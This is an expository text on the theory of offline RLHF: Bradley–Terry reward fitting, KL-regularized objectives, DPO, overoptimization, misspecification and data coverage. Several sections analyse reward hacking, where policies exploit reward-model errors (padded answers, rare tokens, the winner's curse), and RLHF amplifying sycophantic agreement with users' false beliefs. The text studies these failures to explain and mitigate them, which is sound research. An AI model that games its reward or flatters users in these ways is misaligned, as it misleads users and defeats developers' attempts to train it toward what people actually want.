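# Pessimism and coverage theory for reinforcement learning from human preferences

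## Learning a policy from a fixed set of comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about which of two responses to a prompt is better. Developers usually apply it after the model has learned to predict text and imitate example answers. They first use the judgements to fit a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score, and then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. But the judgements concern a limited set of responses, and a language model trained hard against the scores drifts towards other responses, where the scores can be badly wrong. Pessimism, a remedy from reinforcement learning theory, judges each candidate language model by the lowest value consistent with the data. Its effectiveness depends on coverage, meaning how well the data represent the responses that a candidate favours.

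### One prompt, one response

The theory reduces this to a problem with a single decision. A prompt $x$ is drawn from a distribution $\rho$, and the language model returns a complete response $a$ with a true reward $r^*(x,a)$ that nobody observes. Theorists call this a contextual bandit. The prompt is the context, and "bandit" refers to slot machines, where a player pulls one lever and gets one payoff. A language model actually picks the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a response one at a time, but *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) follows the usual practice of treating the whole string as one action. This makes the set of actions enormous. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ strings of length 100, so any dataset contains only a tiny fraction of them.

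A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability $\pi(a\mid x)$ of each response to each prompt; here it is a language model. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before preference training. The value of a policy is its average true reward,

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r^*(x,a)\big].$$

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard formulation, in which the dataset holds $n$ prompts. For each prompt, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ generates two responses independently, and a label marks the preferred response $a_+$ and the rejected one $a_-$. Learning is offline if the learner gets this dataset and no further labels. The aim is a policy $\hat\pi$ with $J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated error. The comparator $\pi^*$ can be any policy we choose to measure $\hat\pi$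 against, not necessarily the best one.

### From comparisons to a reward

Labels carry information about rewards only through some assumption about how people choose. Nearly all of this literature starts from the Bradley–Terry model:

$$\mathbb{P}(a\succ b\mid x)=\frac{e^{r^*(x,a)}}{e^{r^*(x,a)}+e^{r^*(x,b)}}=\sigma\big(r^*(x,a)-r^*(x,b)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two responses have equal reward, each is preferred half the time. A response with one more unit of reward than the other is preferred 73% of the time, and one with two more units is preferred 88% of the time. Many of the guarantees depend on people choosing this way, and whether they do is an open question.

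The formula depends only on the difference between two rewards. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves each choice probability unchanged, and the number added can differ from prompt to prompt. Comparisons therefore determine rewards only up to a constant per prompt, so researchers cannot learn from any number of labels whether the responses to a prompt are all excellent or all dreadful. This ambiguity does not affect the choice of policy, because every policy has to answer every prompt and the constants raise or lower all values equally. It does matter when people compare raw scores. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, shifted each of their reward models so that the initial policy scored zero on average.

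Fitting the reward is ordinary maximum likelihood. From a class $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate functions, the learner picks the one under which the observed labels are most probable:

$$\hat r=\arg\max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\sum_{(x,a_+,a_-)}\log\sigma\big(r(x,a_+)-r(x,a_-)\big).$$

In practice $\mathcal{R}$ is a neural network, typically a language model whose output layer is replaced by one that produces a single number. If annotators compare the same two responses 100 times and prefer one of them 73 times, an unrestricted fit gives that response a reward higher by $\log(73/27)\approx 0.99$. With only one label for the pair, the likelihood keeps increasing as the gap widens, so no finite gap maximizes it. Bounded rewards prevent this in the theory, and having to fit other pairs also constrains a network. Meta trained the reward models in *Llama 2* (2023) for only one pass over the data because longer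 training had led to overfitting.

### The KL-regularized objective

A plug-in, or greedy, method would now maximize $\hat r$ as if it were the truth, which means putting all probability on the top-scoring response to each prompt. Developers usually subtract a cost for leaving the reference policy:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;a\sim\pi}\big[r(x,a)\big]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;a\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}\right].$$

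The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as $\pi$ concentrates on responses that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ seldom gives; $\beta>0$ sets the penalty per unit of divergence. The penalty is meant partly to keep the policy near responses on which the reward model is accurate, though how well it does that is contested. Xiong and colleagues give another reason, which is that developers want varied and natural text as well as reward. They point out that a policy that only maximized a safety score would tend to decline every request. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) instead maximize the learned reward subject to a cap on the KL divergence, and ask how large a cap a given number of comparisons can support.

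The penalized objective has an exact solution. For a fixed prompt, pull out $-\beta$ and move the reward inside the logarithm:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[r(x,a)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}\right]=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)\,e^{r(x,a)/\beta}}\right].$$

The denominator on the right is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Dividing it by its sum, $Z(x)=\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)\,e^{r(x,a)/\beta}$, gives a proper policy,

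$$\pi_r(a\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)\,e^{r(x,a)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

and turns the objective into $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r)$ at that prompt. The term with $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi=\pi_r$, so $\pi_r$ is the optimum.

The table gives the reference probabilities and rewards of the three possible responses to a hypothetical prompt, and the optimal policy at two values of $\beta$.

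| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Optimal policy, β = 1 | Optimal policy, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.002 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.052 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.946 |

Setting $\beta=1$ multiplies the reference probabilities by $1$, $e\approx2.72$ and $e^2\approx7.39$, which gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74. Dividing these by their sum, 2.15, gives the fourth column. At $\beta=0.25$ the multipliers are 1, about 55 and about 2,981, so C gets nearly all the probability. Average reward rises from 0.50 under the reference policy to 1.06 at $\beta=1$ and 1.94 at $\beta=0.25$, with KL divergences of 0.30 and 2.02.

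Computing $Z(x)$ is infeasible for a real language model because the sum runs over every possible string. Practitioners usually avoid computing it by using an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), which repeatedly samples responses from the current policy, scores them and adjusts the policy a little.

### Direct preference optimization

The closed form can also be solved for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging,

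$$r(x,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The intractable term depends on the prompt alone. It is a constant per prompt, and such constants cancel in the Bradley–Terry formula. That cancellation is the central step of *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method of the same name (DPO). Substituting the expression into the likelihood leaves a problem with no reward function in it:

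$$\hat\pi_{\text{DPO}}=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\sum_{(x,a_+,a_-)}\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_-\mid x)}\right),$$

where $\Pi$ is the set of policies the network can represent. The three-response example confirms the inversion. At $\beta=1$ the log-ratios of optimal to reference probability are about −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23, which are the rewards 0, 1 and 2 less the constant $\log Z=0.77$.

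DPO trains directly on the dataset, with no separate reward model and no sampling, but it still fits a reward. If $\Pi$ consists of exactly the policies $\pi_r$ for $r$ in $\mathcal{R}$, and both problems are solved perfectly, DPO returns the same policy as the two-step method and inherits every error in $\hat r$. Its loss also constrains only the gap between the two log-ratios. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how training often lowers the probability of both responses, with a steeper drop for the rejected one. The lost probability must go to other responses, and some researchers suspect that much of it goes to responses that appear nowhere in the dataset.

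### Overoptimization

Practitioners had often noticed that a model could get worse while its reward score kept improving. Gao and colleagues named this overoptimization and measured it, using a large reward model in place of human judges. The large model's score first rose with the learned reward, then fell as the learned reward kept rising. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in DPO and related algorithms. Lambert's examples of what such models produce include long, confident answers that help no more than short ones, and rare tokens repeated because a quirk of the reward model gives them high scores.

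The small example shows the same pattern if C's learned reward of 2 is a mistake and its true reward is 0. As $\beta$ falls, the average learned reward still rises from 0.50 to 1.06 to 1.94, but the average true reward rises from 0.30 to 0.38 and then falls to 0.05.

Overfitting is a different failure, although the same model can have both. A reward model overfits when it fits chance patterns in its training comparisons and so does worse on new comparisons of the same kind. Developers can detect this by testing the model on held-out comparisons, but that test can easily miss an error on a response that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ almost never gives. Suppose C's reference probability is 0.0001, B's is still 0.30, and A's is the remainder. C then appears in about one pair in 5,000, so a reward model that misjudged every such pair would lose at most 0.02 percentage points of held-out accuracy. Yet if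 the model mistakenly gave C a score of 3, the optimal policy at $\beta=0.25$ would give C 49% of the time.

Huang and colleagues call overoptimization a counterfactual problem because the data do not contain all the alternatives, so the learner cannot check what would result from its own choices. Lambert stresses instead that the score never quite measured what users want, a problem that more comparisons of the same kind might not fix. Pessimism mainly addresses the problem of alternatives missing from the data.

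### Why study the offline case

Many developers fill gaps in their data by collecting more comparisons. Meta gathered more than 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2 in weekly batches, sampling responses from its latest models because a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly on the outputs of an updated policy. But Lambert puts the cost of such data at hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, with a typical contract delivering over six weeks, and notes that many teams starting out with RLHF collect no new human data.

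Between batches of new comparisons, the policy trains against a reward fitted to comparisons already collected, so each round contains its own offline problem. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with a small language model. They collected simulated labels on its latest responses before each round and then trained it for 6,000 PPO steps. Overoptimization decreased from round to round, but some remained after the fourth under every design they tried.

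Other developers train entirely on a fixed dataset. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a DPO dataset that pairs responses from a strong model with much worse ones, and *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) reuses a dataset from that project. The preferred responses came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected ones from the far smaller Qwen3-0.6B. Neither model is the reference policy, so these runs are offline but don't meet the standard assumption about where the responses come from.

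There is also a theoretical reason to keep the dataset fixed. Huang and colleagues ask whether offline overoptimization happens because the comparisons lack the necessary information, which no algorithm could overcome, or because existing algorithms use the available information poorly. Earlier results on pessimism in offline reinforcement learning led them to suspect the second cause.

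## Estimation error and misspecification as sources of overoptimization

A learned reward can be wrong because there were too few comparisons, or because even unlimited comparisons of the same kind would not have revealed the true reward. Both errors make the trained policy worse through the same two terms, but only the first goes away with more data.

### A bound with two terms

Write $\hat J(\pi)$ for the value a policy would have if the learned reward $\hat r$ were true. Adding and subtracting $\hat J$ for the comparator and for the learned policy gives

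$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[r^*-\hat r\big]+\big(\hat J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\hat\pi)\big)+\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[\hat r-r^*\big].$$

A plug-in method chooses $\hat\pi$ to maximize $\hat J$. If $\pi^*$ was among the candidates, the middle term cannot be positive, so

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[r^*-\hat r\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[\hat r-r^*\big].$$

The shortfall is at most the amount by which $\hat r$ underestimates the comparator's value plus the amount by which it overestimates the learned policy's value. Comparisons determine the reward only up to a constant for each prompt, and this constant cancels between the two terms. If the learner's objective also includes a KL penalty, the bound gains $\beta$ times the difference between the comparator's KL divergence and the learned policy's.

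Selection affects only the second term. The comparator does not depend on the data, so if the errors in $\hat r$ average zero, its term does too. The learned policy is fitted to $\hat r$, so it shifts toward the responses with the highest estimates, which are disproportionately those whose errors happened to be positive. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is usually someone who overestimated the prize's value.

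Suppose response A has a true reward of 1 and so many comparisons that its estimate is exact. Many rare responses each have a true reward of 0. Their estimates have independent normal errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, roughly what 20 Bradley–Terry comparisons with A would give for each response. The last column shows the results with four times as many comparisons, which halves the standard deviation.

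| Number of rare responses | Average of their highest estimate | Chance that one outranks A | The same chance with four times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.77 | 21% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 1.25 | 90% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | over 99.9% | 3% |

Each estimate is unbiased, but with 1,000 rare responses a greedy learner almost always picks a worthless one. The comparator's term is then 0 and the learned policy's term averages 1.62. The basic argument for pessimism is that if the learner used an estimate that never exceeded the true reward, the learned policy's term could not be positive, and only the error under the comparator would remain.

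One unlucky label can be enough to cause overoptimization. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) construct problems with three responses and true rewards between 0 and 1, where the best response supplies more than half of the data. DPO and two of its variants, IPO and SimPO, still fall more than 0.15 short of the best available policy with probability at least $1/(e(1+e))$, or about 10%. This holds for every $\beta$ and any number of comparisons from two upwards. The 10% is the product of two probabilities. A response one unit worse than another wins a Bradley–Terry comparison 27% of the time, and a response expected to appear once in a dataset appears exactly once with probability about $1/e$. A larger dataset corrects the error on any given response, but there are so many possible strings that others will appear in it about once.

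Rashidinejad and Tian also construct the opposite case, in which the best response is the rare one and loses by chance. Training starts from the best available policy and, with the same minimum probability, makes it worse by more than 0.1. This loss comes through the comparator's term. A pessimistic estimate would not prevent it, because it would value the rare response even lower.

Selecting for noise does not always make quality fall. Gao and colleagues worked out the case in which the learned reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Among responses with a learned reward of $u$, the average true reward is then

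$$\mathbb{E}[r^*]+\big(u-\mathbb{E}[r^*]-\mathbb{E}[\text{noise}]\big)\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(r^*)}{\operatorname{Var}(r^*)+\operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

This always rises with $u$, so the noise reduces the gain from optimization but never reverses it. Their measured curves did turn down, which they attributed mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. In the example with response A, quality falls because all the noise is on the worse responses.

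### Errors that survive unlimited data

Let $r_\infty$ be the reward that fitting would approach with unlimited comparisons from the same source. The error then splits in two:

$$\hat r-r^*=\underbrace{(\hat r-r_\infty)}_{\text{estimation error}}+\underbrace{(r_\infty-r^*)}_{\text{misspecification}}.$$

Estimation error typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ on responses that the data cover, where $n$ is the sample size, but error from misspecification does not depend on $n$. Huang and colleagues analyze only the overoptimization caused by estimation error, as does most of the theory of pessimism.

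Biased labels are one source of misspecification. For example, suppose a user states a false belief, and the reference policy agrees half the time and corrects the user half the time. A correction has a true reward of 1 and agreement has 0, but annotators choose as if agreement carried a bonus of 1.5. They therefore prefer agreement in 62% of comparisons, and a reward fitted to unlimited comparisons places it 0.5 above correction. The KL-regularized optimal policy then agrees 62% of the time at $\beta=1$ and 88% of the time at $\beta=0.25$. The average true reward falls from 0.50 under the reference policy to 0.38 at $\beta=1$ and 0.12 at $\beta=0.25$.

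Coverage is nearly ideal here, since each response supplies half the data. Pessimism about sampling error makes no difference, because the only reward gap still consistent with the labels is wrong. More data makes things worse in one sense, since with only a few labels the plausible gaps would still have included the true one. A stronger KL penalty limits the damage only by keeping the policy near $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, because any policy change that raises the learned reward lowers the true reward.

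Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this failure in general, treating the learned reward as a reflection of the whole population's preferences, so that sampling error plays no part. If $g$ marks the responses that endorse a user's false belief, KL-regularized training changes their frequency by exactly

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\big(g,\;e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}.$$

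When $\beta$ is large, the sign depends on whether agreeing responses have a higher average learned reward than correcting ones. When $\beta$ is small, a few agreeing responses with extreme scores can reverse the sign. In the experiments, reward gaps between agreeing and correcting responses were common and predicted the direction in which behaviour would drift. The proposed remedy subtracts a penalty for agreement from the reward, so developers must already know which behaviour the labels favour and be able to detect it.

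Correcting for one known bias may not prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested a correction for length, the best-known such bias, in DPO-style training. The correction changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, but overoptimization remained and possibly got worse. Smaller models also extrapolated more strongly from length, as one might expect if they have less capacity to represent the other features that make a response good.

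### When staying near the data helps anyway

Misspecification can also occur when the labels are faultless, if the class of reward functions lacks a feature that matters. Suppose correct answers have a true reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, but the reward model depends only on length. The reference policy writes long and short answers equally often, and 80% of the long ones and 20% of the short ones are correct. With unlimited comparisons, long answers beat short ones 64% of the time, and the model scores them 0.57 higher. This reward is crude but useful, since a policy that wrote only long answers would raise the share of correct ones from 50% to 80%.

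Suppose there are also padded answers, which are always wrong and which the reference policy gives once in 100,000 responses. If the difference in length between padded and short answers is eight times the difference between ordinary long and short ones, a model that is linear in length gives padded answers a score of 4.56. The average true reward of the KL-regularized optimum is 0.58 at $\beta=1$ and 0.63 at $\beta=0.5$, but falls below 0.01 at $\beta=0.25$, where padded answers make up 99% of responses.

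Conservatism works here even without sampling error, because the harmful mistake is on responses that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ rarely gives. But the penalty has to depend directly on how rare a response is, because uncertainty computed within a reward class that excludes the true reward can disappear while the error remains. With unlimited data, the fitted reward is the only length-based reward consistent with the data, so a learner that assumed the worst consistent reward would still choose padding.

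*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models such cases by writing the reward as a weighted average of true acceptability and a spurious feature. If the two are related differently in deployment than in the preference data, training on this reward can lower the rate of acceptable outputs even though the reward looked predictive during training.

### Experiments that vary the amount of data

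If estimation error caused all overoptimization, enough comparisons would eliminate it. Gao and colleagues ran an early test in 2022 using reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" model providing the labels in place of people. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that, more comparisons led to higher gold scores and less overoptimization, and larger reward models generally improved faster. Four passes over the same data worked no better than one, but one pass over four times as much data worked substantially better. They found no simple formula for the effect of data size.

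Aouad and colleagues have since proposed one. In their theoretical model, true rewards are independent normal variables with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each response suits a given prompt with probability $p$. With $M$ comparisons and a cap of $K$ on the KL divergence, no method can improve on the reference policy by more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The logarithm arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the maximum of $2M$ normal variables grows very slowly with $M$. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the data term by only about 37% when $p=1$. To test the formula, they labelled pairs with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, trained much smaller ones on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and used each to choose the best of up to 8,192 responses. For the smallest reward model, the peak true reward followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely ($R^2=0.992$).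 A plain logarithm fitted almost as well (0.990), but $\sqrt M$ (0.803) and $M$ (0.571) fitted worse. The slow growth persisted when random noise reversed a third of the labels.

These experiments show how overoptimization responds to data when the labels are right on average. They exclude flattery and other annotator bias by design, and Gao and colleagues name the mismatch between labels and what people intend as a further source of overoptimization that their setup leaves out. The experiments also do not completely isolate estimation error, because a small reward model may be unable to represent a much larger one. This limitation could also explain some of the overoptimization that remained after four rounds of fresh labels in the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, whose reward models had 70 or 160 million parameters, compared with 7 billion for the model supplying the labels.

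A simulation in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) separates the two sources more cleanly. The learner cannot observe the full state of its environment and works from an approximate belief about that state, which distorts the features that go into the reward. The experiment holds the distortion fixed and varies the number of comparisons. More comparisons bring the fitted reward closer to the true one but don't remove the effect of the distortion, and larger distortions generally leave larger errors for the same number of comparisons.

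A richer model can reduce misspecification but increase estimation error. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) compares a scalar reward model with an unrestricted model of preferences, which can also represent cycles (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A). If a scalar reward describes the preferences, the reward model can pool all the comparisons that involve a given response, whereas the unrestricted model learns each pair separately. With $K$ responses and the same number of labels, the upper bound on the largest error is about $\sqrt K$ times as large for the unrestricted model, which leaves more error for optimization to exploit.

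### How much harm a small average error can do

Suppose $\hat r$ has an average absolute error of $\varepsilon$ under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, whatever the cause. If the reference policy gives every response a probability of at least $p$, the error on any response is at most $\varepsilon/p$, so a small enough $\varepsilon$ guarantees a small shortfall. But if $\varepsilon$ is fixed and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the estimated reward for any response with probability below $\varepsilon$ could be off by 1. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) proved more generally that sufficiently low error on a given data distribution guarantees low regret, but that for every fixed level of error, some realistic data distributions permit high regret. They also showed that similar problems persist when training penalizes departures from a reference policy.

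Pairwise accuracy is even less informative about the size of the errors. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that a small pairwise error does not imply a small squared error in the reward. It also proves that no bound on regret in terms of pairwise error and a particular measure of divergence between policies can hold for all problems.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ask when a KL penalty is enough to contain such errors. They use "misspecification" for any error in the learned reward, including error from lack of data. Their answer depends on how often extreme errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than every exponential $e^{-ct}$ with $c>0$. When the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, they prove that some policies have arbitrarily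 high learned reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from it. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average under those policies approaches a value no higher than the reference policy's.

The construction puts a tiny probability on very high learned rewards. Suppose the learned reward exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, and a policy raises that probability to $10/t$. At $t=1{,}000$, this affects 1% of responses and adds about 15 to the average learned reward, with a KL divergence of 0.15. At $t=1{,}000{,}000$, the gain is the same but the KL divergence is about 0.0003. If the tail were exponential, $e^{-t}$, the KL divergence would instead approach 10 as $t$ grows.

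They also prove that if the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, the true reward has no upper limit, and the learned reward has a continuous distribution, then the true value of the KL-regularized optimum grows without bound as $\beta\to0$. Independence is essential, and it is not enough for the error to average zero at every level of true reward. For example, suppose the true reward is standard normal, and the error is zero except when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, where the error is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Selecting for ever higher learned rewards then raises the average true reward only to 1, because nearly all the extreme scores come from responses whose true reward lies between −1 and 1.

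The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked mostly light-tailed. For one of them, they also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Using the best sequence they found 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the learned reward by only about 0.02. They therefore suspect that the overoptimization measured by Gao and colleagues came from dependence between error and quality. Their search covered only a small fraction of possible sequences. The heavy-tailed result shows that bad policies with low KL divergence exist, but not that training would find them. It also doesn't apply when rewards are bounded, as most of the theory of pessimism assumes.

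Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, replace assumptions about tails with one about correlation. They assume that the learned and true rewards have a correlation $\kappa>0$ over responses from the reference policy, and say that reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the learned reward has a lower true value than the reference policy. Let $\hat\sigma$ and $\sigma_*$ be the standard deviations of the learned and true rewards under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For every policy that gives only responses $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ can give, they prove

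$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sigma_*}\;\ge\;\frac1\kappa\left(\frac{\hat J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\hat\sigma}-\sqrt{(1-\kappa^2)\,\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}\right),$$

where $\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}-1]$ is the chi-squared divergence. They state the theorem for decisions over many steps; this is its form for a single response. To see why it holds, split the standardized learned reward into $\kappa$ times the standardized true reward and a remainder uncorrelated with it. The remainder has variance $1-\kappa^2$, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality a policy can raise its average by at most the square root in the formula.

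Without the padded answers, the length-only reward has $\kappa=0.6$. Writing only long answers raises the learned reward by one standard deviation at a chi-squared divergence of 1, so the theorem guarantees a true gain of at least 0.33 standard deviations. The actual gain is 0.6. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) derives a bound from the worst reward with the given correlation, and in this example the bound equals the actual gain.

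Laidlaw and colleagues also trained a language model against a small reward model and treated a larger one's score as the true reward. Training without a penalty reduced the true reward from 16.37 to 9.16. The best KL penalty gave 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty gave 16.94, a difference smaller than the spread among the KL runs.

Their theorem holds whatever the cause of the error, so it offers a form of conservatism that addresses misspecification. Unlike a penalty for sampling error, its penalty does not depend on $n$ and so does not shrink as comparisons accumulate. Developers also have to know $\kappa$, which they cannot compute from the labels if the labels are wrong. In the example of annotators who like agreement, $\kappa$ is −1 and the theorem does not apply.

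## How coverage of the data is measured

Fitting a reward to comparisons makes it accurate on average for the responses that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ tends to give. How far the trained policy falls short of the comparator depends on the reward's error on the responses those two policies give. A coverage coefficient bounds how much larger this error can be than the average error on responses from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Theorists use several such coefficients, and their values for the same policy and data can differ by many orders of magnitude.

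### Density ratios

The simplest coefficient compares the two policies' probabilities for each response and takes the largest ratio:

$$C^\pi_\infty=\max_{x,a}\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}.$$

*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) defines it for decisions over many steps; this is its form for a single response. One very unlikely response can determine the maximum, so Huang and colleagues use the average ratio under $\pi$:

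$$C^\pi=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}\right]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}\right)^2\right].$$

The average $C^\pi$ never exceeds the maximum, and it equals 1 only when $\pi=\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Huang and colleagues include a factor of one-half in the chi-squared divergence, which gives $C^\pi=1+2\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Laidlaw and colleagues leave the factor out, so for them $C^\pi=1+\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Some papers use $C^\pi$ for the largest ratio, but here it always means the average.

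In the first section's example, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives the three responses probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The KL-regularized optimum at $\beta=1$ has ratios of 0.46, 1.26 and 3.43, so $C^\pi_\infty=3.43$ and $C^\pi=1.78$. For a policy that always gives response C, both coefficients are 10.

### From error on the data to error under a policy

Let $e=\hat r-r^*$ be the error in the learned reward. Rewriting an average under $\pi$ as a weighted average under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and then applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

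$$\mathbb{E}_\pi|e|=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,|e|\right]\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^2\right]\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^2]}=\sqrt{C^\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^2]}.$$

The average error under $\pi$ is therefore at most $\sqrt{C^\pi \cdot \text{MSE}}$, where MSE is the mean squared error on the data. With $n$ comparisons, the MSE typically shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, so a policy with $C^\pi=100$ needs about 100 times as many comparisons as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the same bound.

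Suppose the learned reward is exact for A and B but 2 too high for C. The mean squared error is then $0.1\times4=0.4$. At $\beta=1$ the bound is 0.84 and the actual average error is 0.69. For the policy that always gives C, the bound and the actual error are both 2. The bound is tight there because all the error falls on the response that the policy favours. Selection tends to produce this same pattern.

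### One policy or all policies

Applying this inequality to both terms of the earlier bound on a plug-in method's shortfall gives

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le\left(\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}}+\sqrt{C^{\hat\pi}}\right)\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^2]}.$$

We can choose a comparator that the data cover well, but $\hat\pi$ depends on the fitted reward. A guarantee made in advance therefore has to allow for the largest $C^\pi$ among all policies the learner might output, a requirement called all-policy coverage. Under single-policy coverage, the number of comparisons needed depends only on $C^{\pi^*}$. Pessimistic methods usually achieve this by removing the learned policy's term. Huang and colleagues note that, because $C^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}=1$, such a guarantee also means the learned policy is never much worse than $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

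Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, treat this distinction as one of the main differences between results in the field. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that all-policy coverage requires a highly exploratory dataset. For language models, it is sufficient that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives every token sequence a probability of at least $1/C$ (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024, *The Importance of Online Data*). But there are roughly $10^{470}$ strings of 100 tokens, so the least likely one has a probability of at most about $10^{-470}$. If the learner could output any policy, the all-policy coefficient would therefore be at least about $10^{470}$.

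Some conditions lie between the two extremes. Song and colleagues also consider coverage of every policy within a given KL divergence of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A strong KL penalty by itself limits the density ratios of the regularized optimal policy. Two-player games need unilateral coverage, in which the data cover every pair of policies in which one player follows the equilibrium policy.

### Covering pairs of responses

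Since comparisons constrain only differences in reward, the error under a policy has to be measured relative to some baseline. With $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as the baseline, the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[e]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e]\le\sqrt{\frac{C^\pi-1}{2}\;\mathbb{E}_{a,b\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(e(x,a)-e(x,b))^2\big]}.$$

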